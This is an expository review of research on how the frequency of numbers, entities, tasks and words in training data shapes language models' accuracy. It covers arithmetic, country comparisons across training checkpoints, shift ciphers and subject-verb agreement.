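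Corpora with relatively more large numbers were associated with less compressed number lines, and models with less compressed number lines were better at judging which of two numbers is larger. Awad and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The nine models are not nine independent tests because the four corpora provide only four values of α, and models from different developers differ in other ways besides their corpora. Awad and colleagues tested comparison, which doesn't require exact values as multiplication does.

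Cacioli's experiments are a reason not to assume that compression causes errors. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both had compressed number lines, but only Llama was sensitive to ratios much as people are when comparing quantities. The compression was strongest in the later layers, where shifting a number along the line affected the answer little more than shifting it in a random direction.

Two other results do not fit the idea that models represent rare numbers less well. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) reports that the representations of frequent numbers vary more than those of rare ones. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no consistent advantage for frequent numbers in text-embedding models, which convert passages into lists of numbers. But that study inferred frequency from the size of the embeddings instead of counting how often each number appears.

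### Arithmetic from many partial rules

A model could also be more accurate with some numbers than others because of how it calculates. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons in four models, including GPT-J. To find which neurons affect the answer, they replaced a neuron's activation during one calculation with its activation during another and measured how the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough for most of the arithmetic.

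Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron that responds to 226 − 68, for example, responds to any subtraction with a result between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more probable. Others respond when the first number is even, or when an operand falls in a certain range. No single rule gives 158, but together the rules can make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

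Researchers tested the explanation by disabling all the neurons for one rule. On questions where the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other questions. The model still answered many questions correctly because other rules supported the right answer.

This could make accuracy uneven without any stored answers. If the neuron for results between 150 and 180 responds only weakly to 226 − 68, the model may give a wrong answer outside that range, such as 148. Nikankin and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared questions that Llama 3 8B got right and wrong. Plenty of rules applied to the questions it got wrong, but together they gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

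Training would have more opportunities to strengthen the rules that apply to common numbers. That would produce a performance gap between common and rare numbers, and would explain why GPT-J's gap remained after Razeghi and colleagues removed the questions it had probably memorised. This is a conjecture, because Nikankin and colleagues did not compare the neurons with corpus counts. They also studied only models that combine several digits in a token, and note that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

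Errors may also depend on how common the answer's digits are in the training data. Numbers in text roughly follow Benford's law, which gives a leading digit d the probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found this skew in OLMo 2's training corpus, and an even stronger one in the first wrong digit of models' answers. Disabling certain neurons corrected some of the errors. A model could therefore get a sum wrong because of a bias towards common digits, even if both operands were common.

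### Larger numbers in word problems

GSM8K is a widely used set of school-level word problems. In 2025, GSM-Symbolic took 100 of them, made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, and found that 25 models did worse on the new versions. It concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant difference for only eight.

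The new versions also contained larger numbers, which the original researchers had not recognised. To adjust for this, the re-evaluation gave each question a score, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. A question with the numbers 5, 20 and 300 scores about 4.5. Accuracy was lower on questions with higher scores in four of the eight models, and adjusting for the score made the difference between old and new versions non-significant in four. Larger numbers therefore seem to account for part of the drop in some models, although a non-significant difference doesn't prove there is none.

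When the researchers asked the models to write a short Python program for a computer to run, large numbers no longer had a significant effect. The models could evidently copy the numbers and set up the calculation, so they probably went wrong in the arithmetic. This is evidence against the idea that they failed to recognise the larger numbers, at least in the range used in school problems. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, did worse on the new versions even though larger numbers affected them only partly or not at all. The researchers suggest that these two relied on patterns from their training data.

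### Training a model without zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested the most extreme case of rarity by leaving a number out of the training problems. They pretrained a model the size of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on web text with mathematical symbols and nearly all numerals removed. They then trained it on 10,000 additions and subtractions of single digits, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. Zero never appeared as an operand or as the whole answer, but the model did see the symbol at the end of answers such as 10.

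The model learned these problems but could not solve new ones involving zero. Models without language pretraining also failed, as did two existing models with about a billion weights. The researchers gave the existing models new symbols for the digits so that what they had learned about ordinary digits couldn't help. With 64 examples involving zero added to the training set, the pretrained model got more than 60% of the zero problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. Language pretraining roughly halved the number of examples needed.

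This experiment changed the training data, so it is causal evidence that a lack of examples can produce arithmetic errors. But when the researchers left out each of the other digits in turn, the model was much more accurate without a middle digit such as 4 or 5 than without 0 or 9. All the missing digits were equally rare, so something else made some of them harder. The researchers suggest that the model can fill in a missing digit from its neighbours, and that digits at the ends of the range have fewer neighbours. They attribute part of the difficulty with 9 to its role in carrying.

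The experiment doesn't directly explain GPT-J's errors. Zeng and colleagues' model needed about a thousand examples to handle zero well, while even the rarest operands in Razeghi and colleagues' test appear millions of times in the Pile. That should be enough if every appearance were in an arithmetic problem, but most are in dates, prices and page numbers, so GPT-J may still have seen few useful calculations with some of those operands.

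## When in training does a model rely on frequency, and when does it stop?

Razeghi and colleagues tested GPT-J only after its training had finished. The gap in accuracy they found between common and rare numbers could be what remained of an early reliance on frequency that later weakened, or it could have widened throughout training. Chan and colleagues tested models from the first training steps onward. They had the models compare two entities, as in "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" On this task, a model that relies on frequency gives different answers from one that relies on the facts.

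### Three ways to compare two countries

Brazil covers 8.51 million square kilometres and France about 552,000, but France appears three times as often in OLMo 2's training corpus. Asked which country is larger, a model that picks the more frequent name will answer "France" in either word order. A model that picks the first country named will answer "France" if the question begins "Between France and Brazil" and "Brazil" if the order is reversed. Only a model that compares the areas will answer "Brazil" both times. The researchers therefore asked about every pair in both orders.

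How often a country is mentioned correlates with its area (0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model that used only word counts would still predict area better than chance.

To find out which strategy a model was following, the researchers took its answers at each checkpoint and fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns several measurements into a probability. Here it is the probability p that the model picks the first entity:

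p = σ(b + w₁ log(c₁/c₂) + w₂ log(v₁/v₂))

The counts c₁ and c₂ are how often each entity has appeared in training so far, v₁ and v₂ are the true values, such as areas, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The constant b is the same for every pair, so it captures any general preference for the name listed first or second. With France first, the base-10 logarithm of the count ratio is about 0.5 and that of the area ratio is about −1.2. Frequency therefore favours France and area favours Brazil, and the fitted weights show which of them the model's answers follow.

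The researchers then removed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy the regression lost in predicting the model's choices. They call this loss the drop-one accuracy. If the full regression predicts 90% of the choices and a version without the counts predicts 72%, the drop-one accuracy of frequency is 18 points. A high value means the feature explains the model's answers, right or wrong. Because counts and areas correlate, each can partly substitute for the other, so the measure may understate how much both matter.

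### Changing the training data of small models

The researchers trained models with 163 million weights on a corpus of about 1.1 billion tokens for two passes. Models of this size don't learn to compare countries from ordinary text alone, so they mixed in synthetic sentences that state which of two countries is larger, in the same wording as the test questions. They varied the share of these sentences in the corpus.

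| Share of synthetic sentences | Reliance on frequency | Reliance on position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200 | Lasts to the end | Never appears |
| 0.01% | Peaks at step 200 | Lasts to the end | Never appears |
| 0.1% | Peaks at step 200 | Short | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Peaks at step 200 | Absent | Within the first 1,000 steps |

Step 200 comes after only about 52 million tokens, and reliance on frequency had faded by step 1,000 in all four conditions. The synthetic sentences didn't affect this reliance, but they did determine what replaced it. With too few of them, the model came to pick the same position every time. With 1%, it went straight from relying on frequency to choosing the correct answers, and the drop-one accuracy of the true areas reached 18 points by the end.

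A model could get these questions right by memorising the answer for each pair. To test this, the researchers trained another model with 1% synthetic data but left out a random fifth of the 23,220 country pairs. Late in training, the true areas explained its choices on the omitted pairs about as well as on pairs it had seen, so it had not just memorised pairs. But it had seen each country in many other comparisons, and could have worked out a ranking from those without learning any areas from ordinary text.

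The next experiment changed how often each country appeared while keeping the synthetic share at 0.1%. In the ordinary text, with its Zipfian distribution, the most common country appeared 165,998 times and the rarest 26 times. In the evened-out version, almost every country appeared about 10,000 times. Evening out the ordinary text greatly weakened the early reliance on frequency, and evening out the synthetic sentences as well nearly eliminated it. The model also learned the correct comparison earliest when both were even. The pattern was the same for questions about countries' GDP.

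This is causal evidence that uneven frequencies produce the early reliance on frequency, but evening out how often each country appears also changed the topics of the text. This change could account for some of the faster learning. It is less likely to explain the weaker frequency phase, since a model can hardly favour the more frequent country when all are about equally frequent.

For birth years, however, the distribution of the synthetic sentences mattered more than that of the ordinary text when the models compared people's ages. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary text mentions people less often than countries (9,598 times at most in this corpus), which leaves the synthetic sentences with more influence.

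These models relied less on frequency as training went on, but they never stopped entirely. Late in training on Zipfian data, they were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent country.

### The same phases in OLMo 2

Chan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 26 checkpoints from each of four OLMo 2 models, which were trained on natural text with no synthetic sentences. When comparing countries by area, all four models relied first on frequency and then on position. The 13B model began to compare areas correctly after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32B model after about 400 billion, but the 1B and 7B models never did.

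The 1B model's accuracy peaked at 66.7% after 5 billion tokens, then fell as low as 44.3% at 693 billion. Always picking the same position gives exactly 50%, because each pair appears in both orders. The 1B model ended at 60.9% and the 32B model at 84.5%.

Chan and colleagues propose that a model first learns whichever useful cue is easiest, and moves to a more demanding one when that reduces its prediction error further. This explains why the model relies on frequency first, since it can learn frequency from single words. It explains less well why the model then moves to position, which doesn't help on these questions. But training rewards the prediction of all text, and repeating a name from a certain place in the sentence may help elsewhere. The researchers want to know whether induction heads, which copy text from earlier in the prompt, cause the position bias, but they have not tested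 this.

The full set of tasks also covered US states, universities, films and people. It had nine comparisons, each in two directions (for example, "larger" and "smaller"), for a total of 18 variants. At the 32B model's first public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the most important feature in 15 variants, including eight of the nine "smaller" ones, where the more frequent entity is usually the wrong answer. The early preference for frequent names therefore did not come from partial knowledge of the facts.

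The researchers also reran the first 1,000 steps of the 1B model, since 9 billion tokens is already some way into training. Frequency was dominant at step 200 in seven of the nine comparisons. They attribute the other two to noise.

The later phases varied more between tasks, and some tasks skipped one, although the order mostly held. After 84 billion tokens, the 32B model chose the second-named person in both orders for 72.5% of the birth-year pairs. By the end of this stage of training, at 5 trillion tokens, it answered 78.1% of the country-area pairs correctly in both orders, but it still chose the first-named university in both orders for 37.2% of the student-number pairs.

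The OLMo 2 results are only correlational, and they concern a single kind of question, with two named options and a numerical answer.

### Why some models never learn the comparison

The small models needed a minimum share of synthetic sentences, and the OLMo 2 models needed a minimum size. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of threshold in a different task. The researchers mixed web text with invented biographies of 320,000 people and trained models with 70 million weights on the mixture. The models remembered almost nothing from the biographies when these made up 25% of the data or less, but accuracy climbed steadily above 30%. Longer training barely helped; at a share of 20%, one model trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still scored near zero.

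Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model reduces its error most by filling that capacity with whatever is most useful for prediction. Facts that make up a small share of the text reduce error less than general patterns in the rest, so a small model leaves them out altogether. A larger model has room for both, so the required share falls as models grow. The shares are far higher than Chan and colleagues' 0.1%, presumably because five facts about each of 320,000 people take up much more room than the areas of some two hundred countries.

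Limited capacity may be only part of the reason the smaller OLMo 2 models failed. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten fully trained models, including OLMo 2 1B, 7B and 32B, to compare entities such as rivers, buildings and cities, and to give the underlying figures, such as the length of the Danube. Ranking the entities by a model's own figures gave more accurate answers than asking the model to compare them directly. Small models therefore often had figures good enough to compare the entities correctly but did not use them.

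To separate the possible shortcuts, Lehmann and colleagues built sets of questions in which popularity, order and word associations each favoured the right answer half the time. They measured popularity by page views, not by counts from the training data. Models of every size were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the correct entity was the more popular one. The order of the names mattered more, and nearly doubled the chance of a correct answer in the smallest Qwen3 model. The 32B models followed their own figures mainly when those figures were accurate, which the 7B and 8B models did not do. Letting the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning first raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, although in some cases the answer seemed to be fixed before the model produced any figures.

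Finished models also retain a good record of how often a name appeared in training. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) asked two Olmo 3 models which of two entities was more popular and compared the resulting rankings with counts from 7.4 trillion tokens of training data. The average correlation was 0.74 for the 7B model and 0.80 for the 32B model. Frequency is a sensible basis for judging popularity, so this correlation is not a mistake. The result suggests that larger models get better at comparing areas without losing information about frequency.

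### Is it better to even out the data?

Models' early reliance on frequency extends beyond comparisons. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and three architectures. At first, the probability that a model gave a word depended mostly on how common the word was overall. Later it depended more on the preceding words, first one, then two, and eventually at least four. Word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions early on, and at least half of it later. The influence of frequency shrank most in the larger models, but even these still gave common words too much probability for their context.

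Chan and colleagues conclude that flattening the distribution of entities could make training more efficient. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution. Small models trained on invented biographies also went through three phases. They first learned which answers were common overall, then stopped improving for a while, and finally learned facts about individuals. The pause lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the training data.

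Making some people appear much more often than others shortened the pause, because the model could learn how to recall facts from a few familiar examples. It then learned about the rarer people more slowly. An uneven distribution was therefore better when training was short or there were many people to learn about, and changing the distribution during training worked better still. Chan and colleagues cite this study as finding that more balanced data shortened the pause, but it found the opposite. The two studies measure different things, and Chan and colleagues' models needed to learn about only a couple of hundred countries. Whether a more even distribution helps probably depends on how much there is to learn and how long training lasts.

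Frequency also affects which facts a model learns. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the link between how often a fact appears and whether the model recalls it emerges early and strengthens during training. Even after a model stops guessing the more familiar country, it can still know more about familiar countries.

### How often must two terms appear together?

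Frequency may also determine how a model stores a fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it starts from its internal activations for the name, a list of numbers s, and passes them through many layers to reach the activations o that produce the word "trumpet". Each layer does complicated, non-linear calculations. Yet for some relations a single simple formula comes close to the result:

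o ≈ Ws + b

Because the matrix W and the list of numbers b are the same for every musician, the relation has a linear representation. To estimate W, the researchers measured how small changes in s change o and averaged the results over eight examples.

Merullo and colleagues tested the formula in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the formula leads to the same next word as the full model. Causality is how often they can use it to change the model's answer, for instance by altering the activations for Miles Davis so that the model says "guitar". They relied mainly on causality because a model early in training may give the same word for every musician, which the formula can easily match.

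In two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. The correlations with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59) were lower. The counts were taken at up to eight points in training.

On average, causality was above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together often enough. This threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, it did not matter whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on size, but the smallest model needed the most exposure.

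These figures are averages over whole relations, so they don't mean that a model learns a particular fact on its thousandth appearance. Some relations had linear representations below the threshold, and models could answer questions about relations that had none. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, although causality was only 44% and each star appeared with its constellation about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because retraining the models on altered data was too expensive.

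*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment that controlled exposure, although it tested recall and not representations. The researchers inserted invented facts into the training data of models with 360 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The similarity to OLMo 7B's threshold may be a coincidence, because that threshold counts passages that mention both a subject and an object, and many of those passages don't state the fact that links them. A thousand exposures are also not always enough, since Gu and colleagues' models failed after 3,000.

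*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker link with co-occurrence across 28 relations in Olmo 3 7B. Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. The studies are not directly comparable, because this one measured faithfulness, counted co-occurrence over whole documents and tested only a finished model.

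Rohweder and colleagues got a better prediction, with a correlation of 0.74, without using the relation. They estimated what the model was likely to produce about each subject after the words "is known for", and checked how highly the answer ranked. They conclude that a relation has a good linear representation when the subject makes the model likely to produce the answer. Frequent co-occurrence could be one reason for this. Their formula also gave the right capital for 7 of 9 countries in the standard dataset, but for only 5 of 13 rarer countries they had added.

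### Estimating frequencies in an unseen corpus

If linear representations depend on frequency, it should be possible to use their quality to infer something about a corpus that only the model's developer can search. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees, to predict how often a term appeared in OLMo 7B's training data. The inputs were the faithfulness and causality scores, the model's accuracy, and the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They then applied the forest to GPT-J, treating its training corpus, the Pile, as if it were secret and adjusting only for the total number of training tokens.

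The estimated count for an object, such as "The Beatles", was within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% without the two scores and 31% when always guessing the average. In the other direction, from GPT-J to OLMo, the estimates were that close only 49% of the time, compared with 41% for the average. Estimates of how often two terms appeared together were little or no better than guessing the average for OLMo (68% against 67%), but somewhat better for GPT-J (76% against 57%).

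Individual estimates can be far off. The method estimated that the Pile mentions Australia about 3.0 million times, close to the true 3.6 million, but it overestimated mentions of the constellation Boötes by a factor of 346. For Princess Diana, whose true count was 27,094, it estimated 5,826 mentions from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother.

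## Does frequency predict success on other tasks and in stronger models?

Frequency could matter well beyond arithmetic and country comparisons, because language models learn every task by predicting text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Embers of Autoregression*, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, such as decoding ciphers, sorting lists and counting letters. Most of these tasks have one correct answer that a simple procedure will always find, so the answer's frequency in ordinary text shouldn't matter.

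The researchers predicted that models would be more accurate when the task is common in training text and when the answer is a probable piece of text. They expected a probable input to help too, but less often.

### Why the probability of an answer might matter

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People in online forums often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, called rot-13, which turns "owl" into "bjy" and "own" into "bja". To decode a message, a model has to find the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

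P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right is how well the coded message fits a proposed answer, and the second is how probable that answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer fits a coded message, so the first factor should be zero for all the others, and the second should make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero, so the second factor can still affect which answer it gives.

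Suppose a model gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the original word was "owl" and 0.1 if it was "own". After the words "Are they now building a bridge of their", "own" might be a thousand times as probable as "owl". Multiplying the two factors favours "own" by about 111 to 1, so even a model that reads the cipher fairly well gives the wrong word, as GPT-4 did here.

A model has seen few examples of a rare task, so its estimates of the first factor are less reliable. An improbable input has the same effect only if the task depends on having seen that particular input before. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models calculated the two factors separately, not that they actually do.

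### Ciphers, lists and counting

GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. For the probable set, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. For the improbable set, they swapped some words in those sentences for unlikely ones and shuffled the result, turning "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" into "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". They checked the probabilities with GPT-2, so "probability" here means a model's estimate for a whole sentence rather than a count, since the shuffled sentences almost certainly appear in no corpus.

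GPT-4 may have seen some of the news sentences in training, which makes it hard to separate recall from a general preference for probable text. Counting avoids this problem because the list is arbitrary and the answer is a number. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when a list had 30 letters and 17% when it had 29. McCoy and colleagues also found that accuracy was much higher for common numbers than for rarer ones no more than two away, so size could not explain the difference. However, the common numbers tend to be round, and a model that only estimates the length of a list will often give a round number.

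The researchers tested the effect of task frequency by comparing common and rare versions of the same task. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on four of these pairs.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy (%) | Rare version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76 | Shift of 2 | 2 |
| Forming an acronym | First letters | 76 | Second letters | 3 |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80 | Reverse alphabetical order | 32 |
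| Calculating a function | (9/5)x + 32 | 33 | (7/5)x + 31 | 0 |

The common function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no special use. Julius Caesar used the common cipher shift of 3. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common in the public web corpus C4, and under 3% on the other 22.

Reverse alphabetical order might be harder regardless of its frequency. Sorting numbers is a useful comparison because descending order is mentioned in C4 only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, while alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as its reverse. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, scoring 82% for ascending and 80% for descending.

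The probability of the input usually made little difference. The exception was a task that asked for the birthdays of public figures, where GPT-4 scored 99% for the people who appear most often in C4 and 23% for those who appear least often. A model can't work out a birthday from a name, so it needs to have seen the date in training.

The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), adds three models from other companies. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 3, decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it uses a more general method than GPT-4 does. Its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13, so a model can use a fairly general method and still be affected by frequency.

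### Models that reason before they answer

In most of these tests, models were asked to answer straight away. OpenAI trained o1 to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on a September 2024 preview of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

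The effect of task frequency shrank the most. On all five pairs of tasks in the follow-up, o1 scored about as well on the rare version as on the common one. But many of its scores were close to 100%, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did better with 13 when it was not.

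OpenAI hides o1's chains of thought but reports how many tokens they contain, and these counts can differ even when accuracy is nearly the same. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used more tokens for the rare cipher than for the common one, but about the same number for both versions of the other three tasks.

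The probability of the answer still had a large effect on o1. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable, in all four tasks that tested this. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the chain of thought may be biased towards probable text, or that o1 may choose a line of reasoning because its conclusion seems plausible.

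Results from GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, also suggest that writing out the steps makes a model's accuracy depend less on how common the task is. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested it on decoding and encoding English text using shift ciphers. When decoding, GPT-4o listed the letter conversions before answering, and scored 100% with a shift of 3, 80% with 6 and 68% with 9. When encoding, it gave only the answer, and scored 64%, 0% and 0% with the same shifts. The comparison isn't perfect, because encoding also requires the model to write an improbable string of letters.

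Musawi and Lu also had GPT-4o write a table of letter conversions before giving the text. Its tables were correct, but with a shift of 9 it got the text right only 2% of the time. So GPT-4o could state the rule for a rare shift but couldn't apply it reliably.

Fine-tuned models can still ignore a changed rule in a question and follow the usual one. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gives individual examples of this, but no counts of how common each rule is in the training data. OpenAI has released much stronger models since o1, so the size of these effects may be quite different in 2026.

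### Matching the training text to the test

For GPT-4 and o1, researchers had to guess what the training data contained. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained their own models on known corpora. They measured how well the words of a corpus match those of a benchmark with word-level unigram cross-entropy:

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is a word's share of the benchmark and P(w) is its share of the corpus. Each time a word appears in the benchmark, it costs about 10 bits if it makes up a thousandth of the corpus and about 20 bits if it makes up a millionth. The cross-entropy is the average cost, so a low value means that the benchmark's words are common in the corpus. Word order has no effect on it.

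The researchers trained models with 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion weights on 8.5, 26 and 60 billion tokens respectively. The text came from four public corpora, one of which was large enough only for the smallest models. On all ten benchmarks, models scored higher when their corpus had a lower cross-entropy. For example, models trained on C4 outscored those trained on two newer and more highly regarded corpora on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. C4's words were also the closest match for those tests.

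Corpora differ in more than their word frequencies, so Kim and colleagues also varied the training data within single corpora. They ranked documents by how much each improved the match with seven chosen benchmarks, kept between 20% and 80% of them, and trained models on 70 billion tokens from each selection. For each one-bit drop in cross-entropy, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points in one corpus and about 8 in another. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no consistent trend.

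Copies of the test questions in the training data explain little of this. In one comparison, the selected documents raised accuracy by 4.1 points over a random selection, and by 3.4 points after the researchers removed documents that overlapped with the benchmarks.

The choice of documents therefore caused the improvement, but word frequency may not have been the reason, because documents with the right words also tend to have relevant topics and a similar style. The scoring method also matters. Most of these benchmarks take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, which favours familiar wording.

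The measure also failed to rank the corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Grammar and arithmetic depend on how words and numbers relate to one another, which a count of single words can't measure.

### Facts, translation and word problems

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, counted pairs of phrases instead of single words. They matched phrases in a question with phrases of related meaning in the correct answer, such as "wrote Hamlet" and "William Shakespeare". They then searched the Pile for documents that contain both, and estimated from the counts alone how probable the answer should be:

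P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both phrases ÷ occurrences of the question phrase.

The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities from the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. They call the correlation between the two "distributional memorization". When it is high, the model tends to assign higher probabilities to answers that appear more often with the question's phrases in the corpus.

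The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, which consists of factual quiz questions, where it exceeded 0.35 and grew with model size. It was above 0.25 for the more factual subjects in MMLU, which consists of exam-style questions, but fell as models grew. Translation and the school word problems in GSM8K showed no significant correlation. In translation, larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never appear together in the Pile.

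Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory for facts and more on generalisation for reasoning. The evidence about facts is convincing, but the GSM8K result is weak because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. They also treat generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorization, so a model would seem to generalise even if its answers differed from the corpus because they were wrong.

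Pairs of phrases may also be the wrong thing to count for mathematics. In models trained on the same corpus, Razeghi and colleagues found a strong link between accuracy and how often single numbers appear in the corpus. If a model learns a method from worked solutions to other problems, those solutions may not share any phrases with the question.

The translation results show that frequency can predict success even when a model isn't reproducing its data. The larger models did better on languages with more matching phrase pairs in the Pile, but the probabilities of individual phrases did not follow the counts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra text helped the models learn to translate and that some of this skill carried over between languages.

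### Can a model that depends on frequency produce something new?

The cipher results are evidence against the claim that models only repeat their data. o1 decoded 47% of the least probable shuffled sentences, even though the coded versions were almost certainly not in its training data. It may have recalled some of the words individually, since rot-13 is common online. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did something similar when encoding. Recall is a less likely explanation for Claude 3's success with rare shifts.

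New mathematical results are stronger evidence. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao judged in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found this counterexample.

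These discoveries are compatible with frequency effects, which are only differences in accuracy. McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. Their Bayesian argument also implies that the probability of an answer matters less as a model gets better at the task. In the "owl" example, suppose the model learned the cipher well enough to lower its estimate for "own" from 0.1 to 0.0001. It would then favour "owl" by 9 to 1, even though "own" was still a thousand times as probable in that sentence.

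Tests of frequency effects also usually score one answer per question, but a researcher can run a model many times and check the results. A model can therefore solve problems that it would almost always fail on a single try. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 attempts.

The discoveries don't show that frequency has stopped mattering in these models. Testing that would require comparing the models' accuracy on many common and rare problems of similar difficulty.

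### Strong models with unknown training data

Such a comparison would need counts from the training data, which many leading companies don't release, as Ku and colleagues point out. McCoy and colleagues used C4 and the Pile as substitutes, but these may not have the same mix of documents as the models' training data. For example, rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 was better at shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained fewer forum posts and more text explaining ciphers than C4 does.

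Substitutes for real training-data counts also lose information. Mozafari and colleagues found that models' judgements of the popularity of people, places and products matched the counts from their training data more closely than they matched Wikipedia page views.

Models with public training data have often been too weak for these tests. McCoy and colleagues tried an early OLMo model, but its scores were too low to show any trend. Newer, more capable open-data models could allow some of these comparisons. However, even the full pretraining corpus would not include everything a model like o1 learned from, because it also learned from its own attempts at problems during reinforcement learning.

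## Does a model apply a grammar rule equally well to common and rare words?

Grammar is a cleaner test of rule-following than arithmetic, because larger numbers are harder to multiply, while "the teacher confronts" is no harder to get right than "the teacher knows" for anyone who has the rule. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) changed how often certain verbs appeared in the pretraining corpus and trained a new BERT model on each version, so their main results are causal.

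### The rule and three kinds of learner

In English, a present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number. A singular subject takes a verb ending in -s ("the dog runs"), and a plural subject takes the bare form ("the dogs run"). Wei and colleagues write the rule as

NUMBER(subject) = NUMBER(verb),

where the number is either singular or plural. The rule mentions no particular words, so people can apply it to words they have never met. Most English speakers would accept "the gorp adds nothing" and reject "the gorp add nothing" without knowing what a gorp is.

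The researchers compare three hypotheses about how BERT chooses a verb form. One is that BERT is an ideal rule-follower, which correctly identifies every word as singular or plural and always applies the rule. It should then make no mistakes, even when the words are rare or never appeared together in its training data.

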